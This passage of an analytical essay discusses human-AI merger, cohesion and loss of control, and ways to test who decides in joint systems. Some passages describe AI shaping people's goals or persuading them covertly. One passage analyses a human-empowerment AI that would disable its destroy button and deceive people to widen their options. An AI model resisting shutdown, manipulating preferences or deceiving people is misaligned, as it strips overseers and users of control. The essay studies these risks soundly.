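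It may also be hard to find anyone to blame for what a mixed group does. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List suggests holding the company itself responsible in such cases, and argues that something similar might be defensible for AI systems. The University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk on whether a group of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

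List also points out that a group such as a company is made up of people and can't act unless some of them do, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once people have built it and switched it on. A company that gave more and more of its members' work to AI could therefore remain an agent, with the same name and goals, after the people in it had stopped affecting its decisions.

### How independent organisms became parts

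People can usually leave a group they belong to, unlike the cells in a body. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) proposed in *The major evolutionary transitions* that life may have become more complex through a series of changes in how organisms store and transmit information. In many of these transitions, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined in chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. Perhaps two billion years ago, one microbe began to live inside another, and its descendants became mitochondria.

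West and colleagues divide such a transition into two steps. Individuals first begin to cooperate because they benefit from it, as when cells form clumps that predators find harder to eat. The group then becomes a new individual as its members specialise, coordinate through signals and lose the ability to manage alone. Many cooperative groups never reach the second step.

Cheating is the main obstacle. A cell that enjoys the protection of the clump without contributing can spend the energy it saves on reproducing. Its descendants then spread, and the clump may fall apart. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative anyway:

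rB > C

Here B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely they are related. For full siblings r is ½, so natural selection favours giving up one offspring only if the sibling gains more than two. For genetically identical cells r is 1, so it favours helping whenever B exceeds C. A skin cell loses nothing by never having offspring, because the body's reproductive cells pass on the same genes. West and colleagues note that organisms became permanently multicellular only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing. Slime moulds, whose separate cells gather when conditions are harsh, still have to cope with cheats.

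Partners from different species need another way to align their interests. Mitochondria pass from mother to child, so they leave descendants only if she does. Bean plants and their relatives give more resources to root bacteria that cooperate more. One squid species uses glowing bacteria as camouflage and gets rid of any that don't glow. Joining genes together also suppresses competition between them, which is why Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls the chromosome a "conflict-mediating institution".

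These arrangements rarely remove all conflict. In some plants, the mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, because mitochondria usually pass to the next generation only through seeds. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that insects had important conflicts from the start of colony life, for example over who would replace the founding queen. Conflict remained important after each transition because it could still disrupt the new individual.

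Biologists disagree about whether human societies belong on the list of major evolutionary transitions. Szathmáry includes societies with language, which gave people a new way to pass on information. West and colleagues count only transitions that create a new kind of individual, and they exclude humans because people depend too little on their groups and have too much conflict within them.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks that humans and AI could still become a single evolutionary individual. Children would have to inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes, so that natural selection could act on the pair. Copying the parents' algorithms to the child's device would achieve this. But this inheritance would be hard to maintain, because human generations last decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months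 and could change every family's assistant overnight. If people and AI become one system, companies' design decisions will probably matter more than natural selection. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more it would take for the pair to have one mind.

### What the parts gave up

The parts lost the ability to reproduce by themselves. As *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains, natural selection also began to act on the whole instead of on each part. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes and depend on genes in the cell's nucleus for more than 1,000 of their proteins. Most worker ants never reproduce. An adult human body kills tens of billions of its own cells every day, and a cell that escapes this control and keeps multiplying can become a cancer.

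Proposals such as "organic alignment" take biological cooperation as a model for AI. Evolution often reduced conflict by punishing uncooperative parts or leaving them unable to survive alone. Losing its independence doesn't wrong a mitochondrion, which presumably feels nothing, but people have lives of their own that a larger system could sacrifice. Applied to people, the same methods would produce a society that was peaceful but that its members couldn't leave.

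### Why cohesion is neutral

Mutual dependence protects the parts of a system only while the dependence lasts. In autumn, honeybee workers drive the drones out of the hive, and the drones soon die because they can't forage for themselves. The colony feeds them all summer because it needs them to mate with new queens, and it stops when that need ends. People could lose the same protection if AI took over their work.

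Shared goals seem a safer basis for a good system, but it matters how the humans and machines came to share them. Imagine two ministries in which officials and AI agents agree on almost everything. In the first, the officials decide to build homes near railway stations, and the agents draft plans to match. When residents convince the officials that this was a mistake, the agents revise the plans. In the second, the agents propose whatever officials approve fastest, and after some years the officials can't imagine wanting anything else.

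Both ministries would stop working without their agents, and both act as a unit. The officials and agents agree more completely in the second ministry, so by these measures it is more cohesive. But its officials have less say over what it does, and the residents may have none.

Too little cohesion can also be harmful. Two rivals who can't coordinate may both build weapons that neither wants, and the smallpox campaign needed many governments to work towards a single goal. Cohesion makes a system better at whatever it does, whether that helps or harms its members. Trust and coordination help a surgical team save more patients, but they also help a cult stop its members from leaving.

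## Merging with AI compared with losing control to it

If cohesion can help or harm the people inside a system, so could merging with AI. Its advocates usually present it as a way to avoid losing control, because people who can't stay ahead of AI could become part of it instead. But they have proposed at least five kinds of merger, which differ in what joins what and in how people would keep a say.

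### Symbiosis, implants and one team

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which can't live without each other. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for instance by looking things up or plotting graphs. He wanted a computer to do that work in conversation with a person, through better displays and programming languages. People would still set the goals, ask the questions, judge the results and handle very rare events.

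Licklider added that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He expected machines to overtake the brain eventually, and thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500. He refused to use the word symbiosis for some partly automated systems of his day, in which people did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped".

Elon Musk's long-term aim, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*, is a symbiosis between humans and AI that would stop governments and large companies from monopolising intelligence. His company Neuralink makes brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a computer. He already counts phones and computers as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which he associates with drives, and the cortex, which does the thinking.

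Musk thinks people communicate with this third layer too slowly. He estimates that a person's output, averaged over a day, is less than one bit per second. For a fast AI, he says in a quotation on muskwiki, a site about his ideas, talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". His estimate is plausible. One bit per second is 86,400 bits a day, or about 15,000 words at roughly one bit per letter of English, which is close to what many people speak in a day. Musk thinks people with implants would keep some influence because the third layer would serve the other two. If billions of people had implants, he says in remarks collected by organism.earth, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will".

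In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that people might merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains or just by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He believed the merge had already begun, because algorithms were changing how people felt and behaved while people improved the algorithms. He called it "probably our best-case scenario" because he thought two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would fight, whereas members of one team could look after each other. He didn't explain how people would keep a say on the team, and his admission that he had been badly addicted to the internet suggests this could be hard.

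Altman now gives priority to human control. In early November 2026 he wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*. Later that month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

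They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people, because language models were already better than people at predicting text in 2022.

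In 2017 Altman hoped that people and AI would stop being two sides, whereas in 2026 he wants to keep one side from getting too far ahead of the other. He hasn't given up on merging, though. OpenAI would loosen the limits on AI as human abilities grow, and Altman is, in a personal capacity, a co-founder of Merge Labs, which wants to link brains to AI. Merging is now meant to help people keep up with AI, and so stay in control of it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a related case for fusing people with machines, arguing that limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion.

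### Uploads and organic alignment

Mind uploading would mean copying a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. According to Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love this. Uploading would replace the brain with software rather than connect it to anything, and the software could then exchange memories with other uploads or with AI systems. Nobody has come close to doing it. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

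The philosopher Émile Torres asks who would own the computers that uploaded people live on. This matters because the owner could pause, copy or edit those people. They would need to own or govern the machines to have as much control over their own minds as people have now. Torres also predicts that billionaires would keep everyone else out, which is a guess about the billionaires' motives. Torres misreads Altman in claiming that even his best case ends with most people enslaved and eliminated, because Altman proposed merging as a way to avoid that sort of conflict.

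Softmax, a company co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear, proposes joining whole agents instead of brains and machines. Its paper *Align to flourish* contrasts "organic alignment" with hierarchical alignment, in which somebody at the top gives an AI its rules or orders. Softmax argues that a hierarchy works until the rules or the person on top are wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter. In organic alignment, agents that depend on each other take on different roles and share a goal, the flourishing of the group. Softmax trains AI agents in simple game-like worlds, hoping that small groups will learn to act as larger agents, which can then form groups of their own. It eventually wants people to join them.

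People would keep a say as members of the group, but how much is unclear. Softmax bases its model on cells, and writes that an organism's goals aren't "some simple sum of the goals of the parts". Musk, by contrast, promises an outcome that is the sum of what people want. If a group's goals can differ from its members' goals, a flourishing group could want something that few of its human members want. Softmax is right that a person at the top can be wrong, but a group can be wrong too, and its members need some way to correct it when it is.

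Competition is a further problem. Suppose two groups of people and AI systems start out the same size. One consults its human members on everything and grows by 9% a year, while the other ignores them and grows by 10%. After a century, the second is about two and a half times as large as the first. A rule that every group must include people might not help much, because the easiest way to obey it would be to keep some people comfortable and never consult them. Defenders of organic alignment could reply that the groups might agree to punish any that exclude people from decisions. That could work, but somebody would have to enforce the agreement, which would bring back some of the hierarchy that Softmax wants to avoid.

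### Brain implants in 2026

The technology for Musk's version is at an early stage. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down in a swimming accident, received Neuralink's first implant. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, describes how a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex so that he could move a cursor by thinking about it. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies since then. In November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the implant remains experimental and that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis.

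China's regulator approved an implant called NEO in March 2026, the first invasive brain-computer interface to be cleared for clinical use, according to Chu in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. On 13 July, a patient in Shanghai whose hand function had been impaired since a car accident ten years earlier became the first to receive it commercially. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) explains that NEO picks up signals from just outside the brain's protective membrane and uses them to control an external device that moves the hand.

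These devices send a person's intentions to a machine. Arbaugh decides where the cursor goes, and the implant does nothing to change where he wants it to go. It merges him with AI no more than a computer mouse would, and it has given him back some control over his life.

Merge Labs has raised $252 million to develop an interface that would detect brain activity with ultrasound, helped by proteins that attach to neurons and strengthen their signals. Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in usable form, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. For example, no gene therapy can yet deliver such proteins across enough of the brain. Ultrasound may also be able to change brain activity, so a later device might change what people want as well as carry out their wishes.

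Even a device that only reads the brain could influence decisions. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). When a signal is unclear, the AI has to guess what the person meant. Someone who sees a reasonable guess on the screen may well accept it as what they had in mind, as the volunteers did when researchers added a word to their lists.

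### The argument that merger is not a loss

Altman's picture of one team suggests that merging can't be a loss of control. People lose control to something else, such as a rival or a machine, and after a merger there is no separate party to lose it to.

But people can lose control without anyone gaining it, like the office that received a thousand information requests at once. And even when two sides merge, the members of each can end up with more or less say than before. When England and Scotland merged in 1707, the English parliament ceased to exist, so Scots could no longer lose control to it. They had 45 of the 558 seats in the new British House of Commons. The treaty also protected Scotland's courts and gave its merchants access to English colonies. In 1713 Scottish peers tried to dissolve the union, and lost in the House of Lords by four votes. Scots could still have lost control within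 the single country, and whether they had depended on their seats, their guarantees and their chances of getting out.

The argument therefore also depends on the premise that the human part still shapes what the whole does. Musk tries to support this premise with his account of the brain. He says the cortex is far cleverer than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to make it happy. If a digital layer treated the whole brain the same way, people would stay in charge of something much more intelligent than themselves.

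The comparison is weaker than it looks. In another account of Musk's idea, in Inverse, the cortex "tries to control the limbic system", which would put the cleverer layer in charge. Both accounts are partly true, since people use their intelligence both to get cake and to refuse it. The parts of a brain also grow and die together, whereas a company would build the digital layer and could update it overnight or switch it off without harming itself. Musk expects the new layer to be benign, which assumes what the argument is meant to show.

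### From a calculator to a rubber stamp

Adding AI to a job one step at a time makes it easier to see where the premise fails. Amina runs a foundation that receives 400 grant applications a year and can fund 20 of them.

| Step | What the machine does | What Amina does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A calculator adds up the budgets | Everything else |
| 2 | AI removes applications that break her rules | Reads the rest and chooses |
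| 3 | AI summarises and scores every application | Reads the summaries and chooses |
| 4 | AI proposes 20 grants and gives reasons | Reads the reasons and changes a few grants |
| 5 | AI proposes 20 grants | Approves them unread |
| 6 | AI also rewrites the rules to fit past approvals | Approves the new rules unread |

Amina is in control at step 1. By step 6 the AI is learning from her approvals, but she approves everything, so it learns nothing about what she wants. The rules can drift in any direction without her objecting. She has lost control of what her foundation does, even though she has signed every grant.

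The steps in between are less clear, partly because the amount of work the AI does isn't a good guide to how much control Amina has. She may gain control at step 2 if she was too tired to read the last hundred applications properly. She could lose a lot of control at step 3, even though she still makes every choice, if the summaries leave out what she would have cared about most.

She could also keep control at step 5 if she wrote the rules herself and read a random 20 of each year's 400 applications to see whether she agreed with the AI's decisions. If the AI were getting one in ten wrong, she would have about an 88% chance each year of finding at least one mistake, and could then go back to step 4. Without such a check, the foundation does what she wants only as long as the AI happens to do what she wants.

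Merger becomes loss of control when a person's wishes stop affecting what the whole system does, or when the person can no longer find out whether they do. There is no exact step at which this happens, and it may happen at different steps for different decisions. The two ends of the process are still different, just as midnight is dark even though nobody can name the minute when day becomes night. People can also draw a line where there isn't a natural one, as most countries do when they set the voting age at 18. A foundation's trustees, for example, could require a person to read every application over a certain amount.

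The blurring can go deeper, though, because by step 6 the AI's reports may have shaped what Amina wants, as the drafts shaped what the minister wanted. Licklider foresaw a mild version of this. If a person and a computer both look for precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do, it is hard to separate their contributions. But even when we can't divide the credit for a decision, one side may not have mattered, since the rubber stamp's decisions also match the AI's on every grant.

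### How well people and AI work together

People are more likely to keep shaping a joint system if they have something to contribute. Chess offers the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who had stronger ones. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed their win to their method of working with the machines.

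For years people cited this victory as proof that a human and a computer together would beat either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, almost every game is now a draw. The human partner was valuable for perhaps 15 years, which is within the range Licklider gave.

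Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked at a much wider range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Two of the experiments show how the result depends on who is stronger:

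| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling species of birds apart | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were better than the AI at recognising birds also seem to have known when to ignore it, while people who were worse than it at spotting fake reviews overruled it at the wrong times. The same pattern held across the experiments, where combining people with AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better at the task and worsened them by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combinations did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images, but only about a tenth of the results involved creating anything. Hardly any of the experiments had people do one part of the work and AI another, so they provide little evidence about the kind of partnership Licklider had in mind.

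Most of those experiments used AI that was much weaker than today's, but people using newer chatbots can still do worse than the chatbots alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 British adults on medical scenarios. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who looked for information in their usual way.

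Creative work looks more promising. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. Individuals with AI came up with ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. This shows that AI helped people, but the experiment didn't test AI working alone, so it doesn't show whether people improved on what AI would have produced without them.

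These experiments don't show that people should always defer to a more accurate AI, because the tasks had correct answers or agreed standards. Whether Amina should fund schools or museums has no correct answer to check against, and an AI can't be more accurate than she is about what she wants unless she has missed some fact about it. The evidence is a reason not to rely on people to catch a stronger system's mistakes, but people can still choose its goals.

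### Whether people lose the skills they need

Amina's random checks work only if she can still recognise a bad decision. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for a similar loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before the clinics introduced it with that in the three months after.

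The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it. If AI caused the whole drop, a few months of using it reduced these doctors' detection rate by about a fifth.

Even the doctors who had AI after the change found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before. Randomised trials elsewhere have generally found that AI raises detection, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients or the workload, since the clinics did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. It is reasonable to suspect a loss of skill, but the study doesn't show how large the loss was.

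A randomised experiment found a clearer effect on people who were still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to use a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Some AI users did much better than others, especially those who asked it to explain things instead of only asking for code. People may therefore be able to work with AI and keep their skills, but employers who care mostly about speed have little reason to make sure they do.

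Skilled people can also stop using their skills when they see an AI's answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists X-rays with suggested ratings that they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion chose correctly only 20% of the time. All of them were reading the images, which is considerably more than Amina does at step 5.

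### The slower partner as passenger

Even a skilled human partner may be too slow to matter. According to Verdict, Musk told an audience in 2019 that people would be left behind even if AI were benign, but that with a fast enough interface "we can actually go along for the ride". Critics of merging could use the same phrase to state their objection, because going along for the ride doesn't mean having control.

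The faster an AI gets, the more human review slows the work relative to letting the AI work alone. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to review it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in about five minutes, but the review still takes an hour and now accounts for more than 90% of the total time. A competitor that drops the review can do the same job twelve times faster. Even if an implant doubled the reviewer's speed, the competitor would still be more than six times faster.

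An implant might not even double the reviewer's speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second. If the bottleneck is in the brain rather than the fingers, a faster connection won't help much, and they suggest that a telephone would serve Musk just as well. This doesn't apply to someone like Arbaugh, whose bottleneck was in his body. Nobody knows how to build a device that speeds up thinking itself, though Musk could reply that a future one might.

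A better reply is that control doesn't depend on speed. A company's shareholders may meet only once a year and still be able to replace its directors. A taxi passenger can choose the destination without touching the wheel. People could set the goals of a joint system and leave it to work out the rest. This answers the objection as long as they understand the options well enough to choose and can still change the system's goals when they change their minds. Shareholders rely on auditors to tell them what the directors have been doing, and experience has taught them that the auditors must be independent of the directors.

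Competition could still push people out, because a rival can save time by skipping even an hour a week of human goal-setting. OpenAI argues that the leading companies should all accept the same limits, so that careful ones don't fall behind. The same approach could apply to human review. If every company had to include it, none would gain by dropping it. But while a regulator can easily check whether a person signed off on a decision, it would be much harder to check whether that person made any difference.

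## How to tell who decides within a joint system

Checking whether a person made a difference is even harder when AI has helped form what that person wants. If an AI system persuaded a whole country to want what the AI was already going to do, people there would still set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By Chin and colleagues' definition, they would be in control all their lives, even though the AI chose their goals.

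*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes the same problem from the developer's side. Developers who judge an AI system only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences can't tell whether it respects people's choices or changes what they want. Kanwal and Tran also think AI can't avoid influencing people to some extent, because people form many of their preferences while choosing and talking. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor tells them how many patients survive rather than how many die, though the odds are the same. An AI system also affects a choice by listing the options. The goal-shaping problem is to distinguish this everyday influence from influence that takes the decision away from people.

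### Three towns and five tests

Three imaginary towns make the problem easier to study.

- Alder has a trusted adviser. Its council asks an AI system about every large decision and follows the advice nine times out of ten. The adviser gives its reasons, and councillors check some of them.
- Birch has a manipulated majority. An AI system selects and writes most of the local news, and its owner wants to build a data centre in the town. Over five years, support for the data centre rises from 30% to 70%, and residents approve it in a fair vote.
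- Cedar's residents are well-kept dependants. An AI system runs the town, and people are healthy, well off and contented. The council stopped meeting years ago, and no resident knows how to run the waterworks.

Five questions could test whether the people in a joint system decide. Can they block a decision (veto)? Would the outcome differ if they wanted something else (counterfactual influence)? Can they undo a decision and take back the authority to decide (reversibility)? Would they still approve of a decision after learning how it, or their own wish for it, came about (reflective endorsement)? How many different outcomes could they bring about (range of options)?

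| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Yes | Yes | Only by cutting off the water |
| Counterfactual influence | Yes | Yes, on voting day | Only in private life |
| Reversibility | Yes | In law, but the same news would shape the next vote | No |
| Reflective endorsement | Probably | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| Range of options | Wide | Wide | Wide in private life, narrow in public life |

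### Blocking, changing and undoing a decision

A veto is easy to write into law, but people can have one without deciding much. Birch's residents could have voted against the data centre but didn't want to. Cedar still has an off switch in the town hall, but using it would also stop the pumps. Even a veto that people can safely use only lets them refuse. If Alder's adviser never proposed a library and the councillors never thought of one, the councillors could reject plans for years without getting one.

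Counterfactual influence is a better test because it measures whether people's wishes affect the outcome. Birch passes on voting day, since residents would have stopped the data centre if they had turned against it by then. But Birch probably fails when the test is applied to residents' wishes five years earlier. If support had started at 10% instead of 30%, the owner could have run a stronger campaign, and the town would probably have approved the data centre anyway.

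Good advisers change minds too. If Alder's bridge is about to collapse, the adviser will urge the council to close it, even if the councillors are fond of it. But the adviser would have given different advice about a sound bridge. In Birch, the merits of the data centre made no difference, and if the owner had wanted a golf course, residents would probably now want one too. So one way to find out who decides is to vary the facts and each party's wishes separately, and see which changes affect the outcome. Auditors can do this with a copy of an AI adviser by giving it different instructions and comparing its recommendations, but they can't do it with a human adviser.

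Reversibility matters most in Cedar. Sienicki and Sienicki call people permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it, and note that this could happen amid prosperity. People can avoid this if they keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Cedar has none of these. It could have gone back to running the waterworks without AI in the first year, when the old staff still lived there. A town that wants to keep this option should therefore practise using it, perhaps by running the pumps without AI for a day each year.

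### Approval that survives the facts

Of the five tests, reflective endorsement gives the clearest warning about Birch. Residents who learned that the data centre's owner had been choosing their news would probably feel cheated, and many would change their minds. But learning where a wish came from doesn't always weaken it. A woman who loves music because her parents took her to concerts can know this and love it just as much.

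Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. He approves of taking the drug, but he would take it even if he didn't approve. Cedar's residents may be in the same position. They could learn everything about how the town works and still sincerely prefer it, but they would get the same town even if they hated it.

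Kanwal and Tran use endorsement to constrain AI systems. They judge everything that happened by what the person wants at the end, and limit how much the person may regret it. This would count against a chatbot whose advice people come to resent. But the chatbot may have shaped those final preferences, so a system that changed someone thoroughly enough would pass.

They therefore also say that an AI system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate, and they limit how far and how fast it may shift those preferences compared with a baseline. Suppose support for a data centre rose from 30% to 35% over the same five years in a similar town with ordinary news. The AI-written news would then account for 35 points of the 40-point rise in Birch.

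Kanwal and Tran accept that choosing the baseline takes a moral judgment. For an AI tutor, the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than a child left alone. Leaving people alone is also a poor baseline when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

### Measuring options in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of options in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what happens afterwards:

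empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state of the world, and p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. H is entropy, as in Ashby's law. The mutual information, I, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Empowerment is the highest value of I across all possible choices of p(a).

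Suppose a mayor can have a school, a park, a clinic or a market built on an empty site, and always gets what she picks. If she picks each a quarter of the time, learning her choice removes all 2 bits of uncertainty about what will be built. No other pattern of choices would remove more, so her empowerment is 2 bits.

Now suppose an AI system overrides her and builds a clinic whatever she picks. The outcome is already certain, so her choice removes no uncertainty and her empowerment is 0. It would also be 0 if the AI built something at random, because knowing her choice would leave all 2 bits of uncertainty about what gets built.

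A different AI system leaves all four options open but talks the mayor into choosing the clinic every time. Her actual choices carry no information, because they never vary. But her empowerment is still 2 bits, because it is a maximum over everything she could do. Measuring only her actual choices wouldn't help, because a mayor who had wanted a clinic since childhood would also score 0.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal, they estimate C, the probability that someone who had that goal would reach it, with a discount for delay. With the setting they prefer, a person's power in bits is

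power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

If the mayor can achieve any of her four goals for certain and without delay, her power is again log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, her power is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0, the same as that of a mayor with one certain outcome and no choice. It falls this far because the measure squares the probabilities, which gives extra weight to reliability.

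Their estimates of C use a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes and what they expect others to do. Suppose an AI system falsely convinces the mayor that only a clinic would fit on the site. Her empowerment in Klyubin's sense is still 2 bits, because all four choices would work if she made them. But a mayor who wanted a school would no longer ask for one, so her power falls to 0 under a model that includes this belief. The measure can therefore detect lies about what is possible, but it can't detect an AI that changes which building she wants, because by design it doesn't take people's actual goals into account.

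Heitzig and Potham also combine many people's power into one score that protects those who have least. With one simple setting, the score for two people is −log₂(2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂), where I₁ and I₂ are their individual powers. Two people with 2 bits each score 1. If one of them loses every choice, the score falls below 0, however much power the other gains. By this measure, a government couldn't make up for taking every choice from its citizens by giving its officials more power.

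In one analysis, an AI system that tried to increase human power would typically ask people to confirm once before it did something irreversible, if they gave the wrong order about one time in ten. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good. An AI system that tried to give people more options could therefore take away their veto.

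It might also deceive them. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a bridge, but only if they expected the other to help. The AI could get the bridge repaired and leave both with more options by telling each that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising false beliefs of this kind. To discourage dependence like Cedar's, they would have the AI plan as if it might one day start acting at random. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), tried the approach in a simple simulated world and called for tests with real people.

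### How far AI changes what people want

Birch's concern matters because AI is very good at changing people's minds in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policies by text message, and members of the public rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

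Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

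The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were hardly any more likely to suspect lies when more of the claims were false. So people may need someone else to tell them how they came to hold a view before they can decide whether to keep it.

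Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks for eight weeks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

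The single conversation moved support by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no change, although a more sensitive scale showed a slight effect. One reason is that 40% of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention the policy, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. Passing remarks also had little effect on those who saw them. Users rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased.

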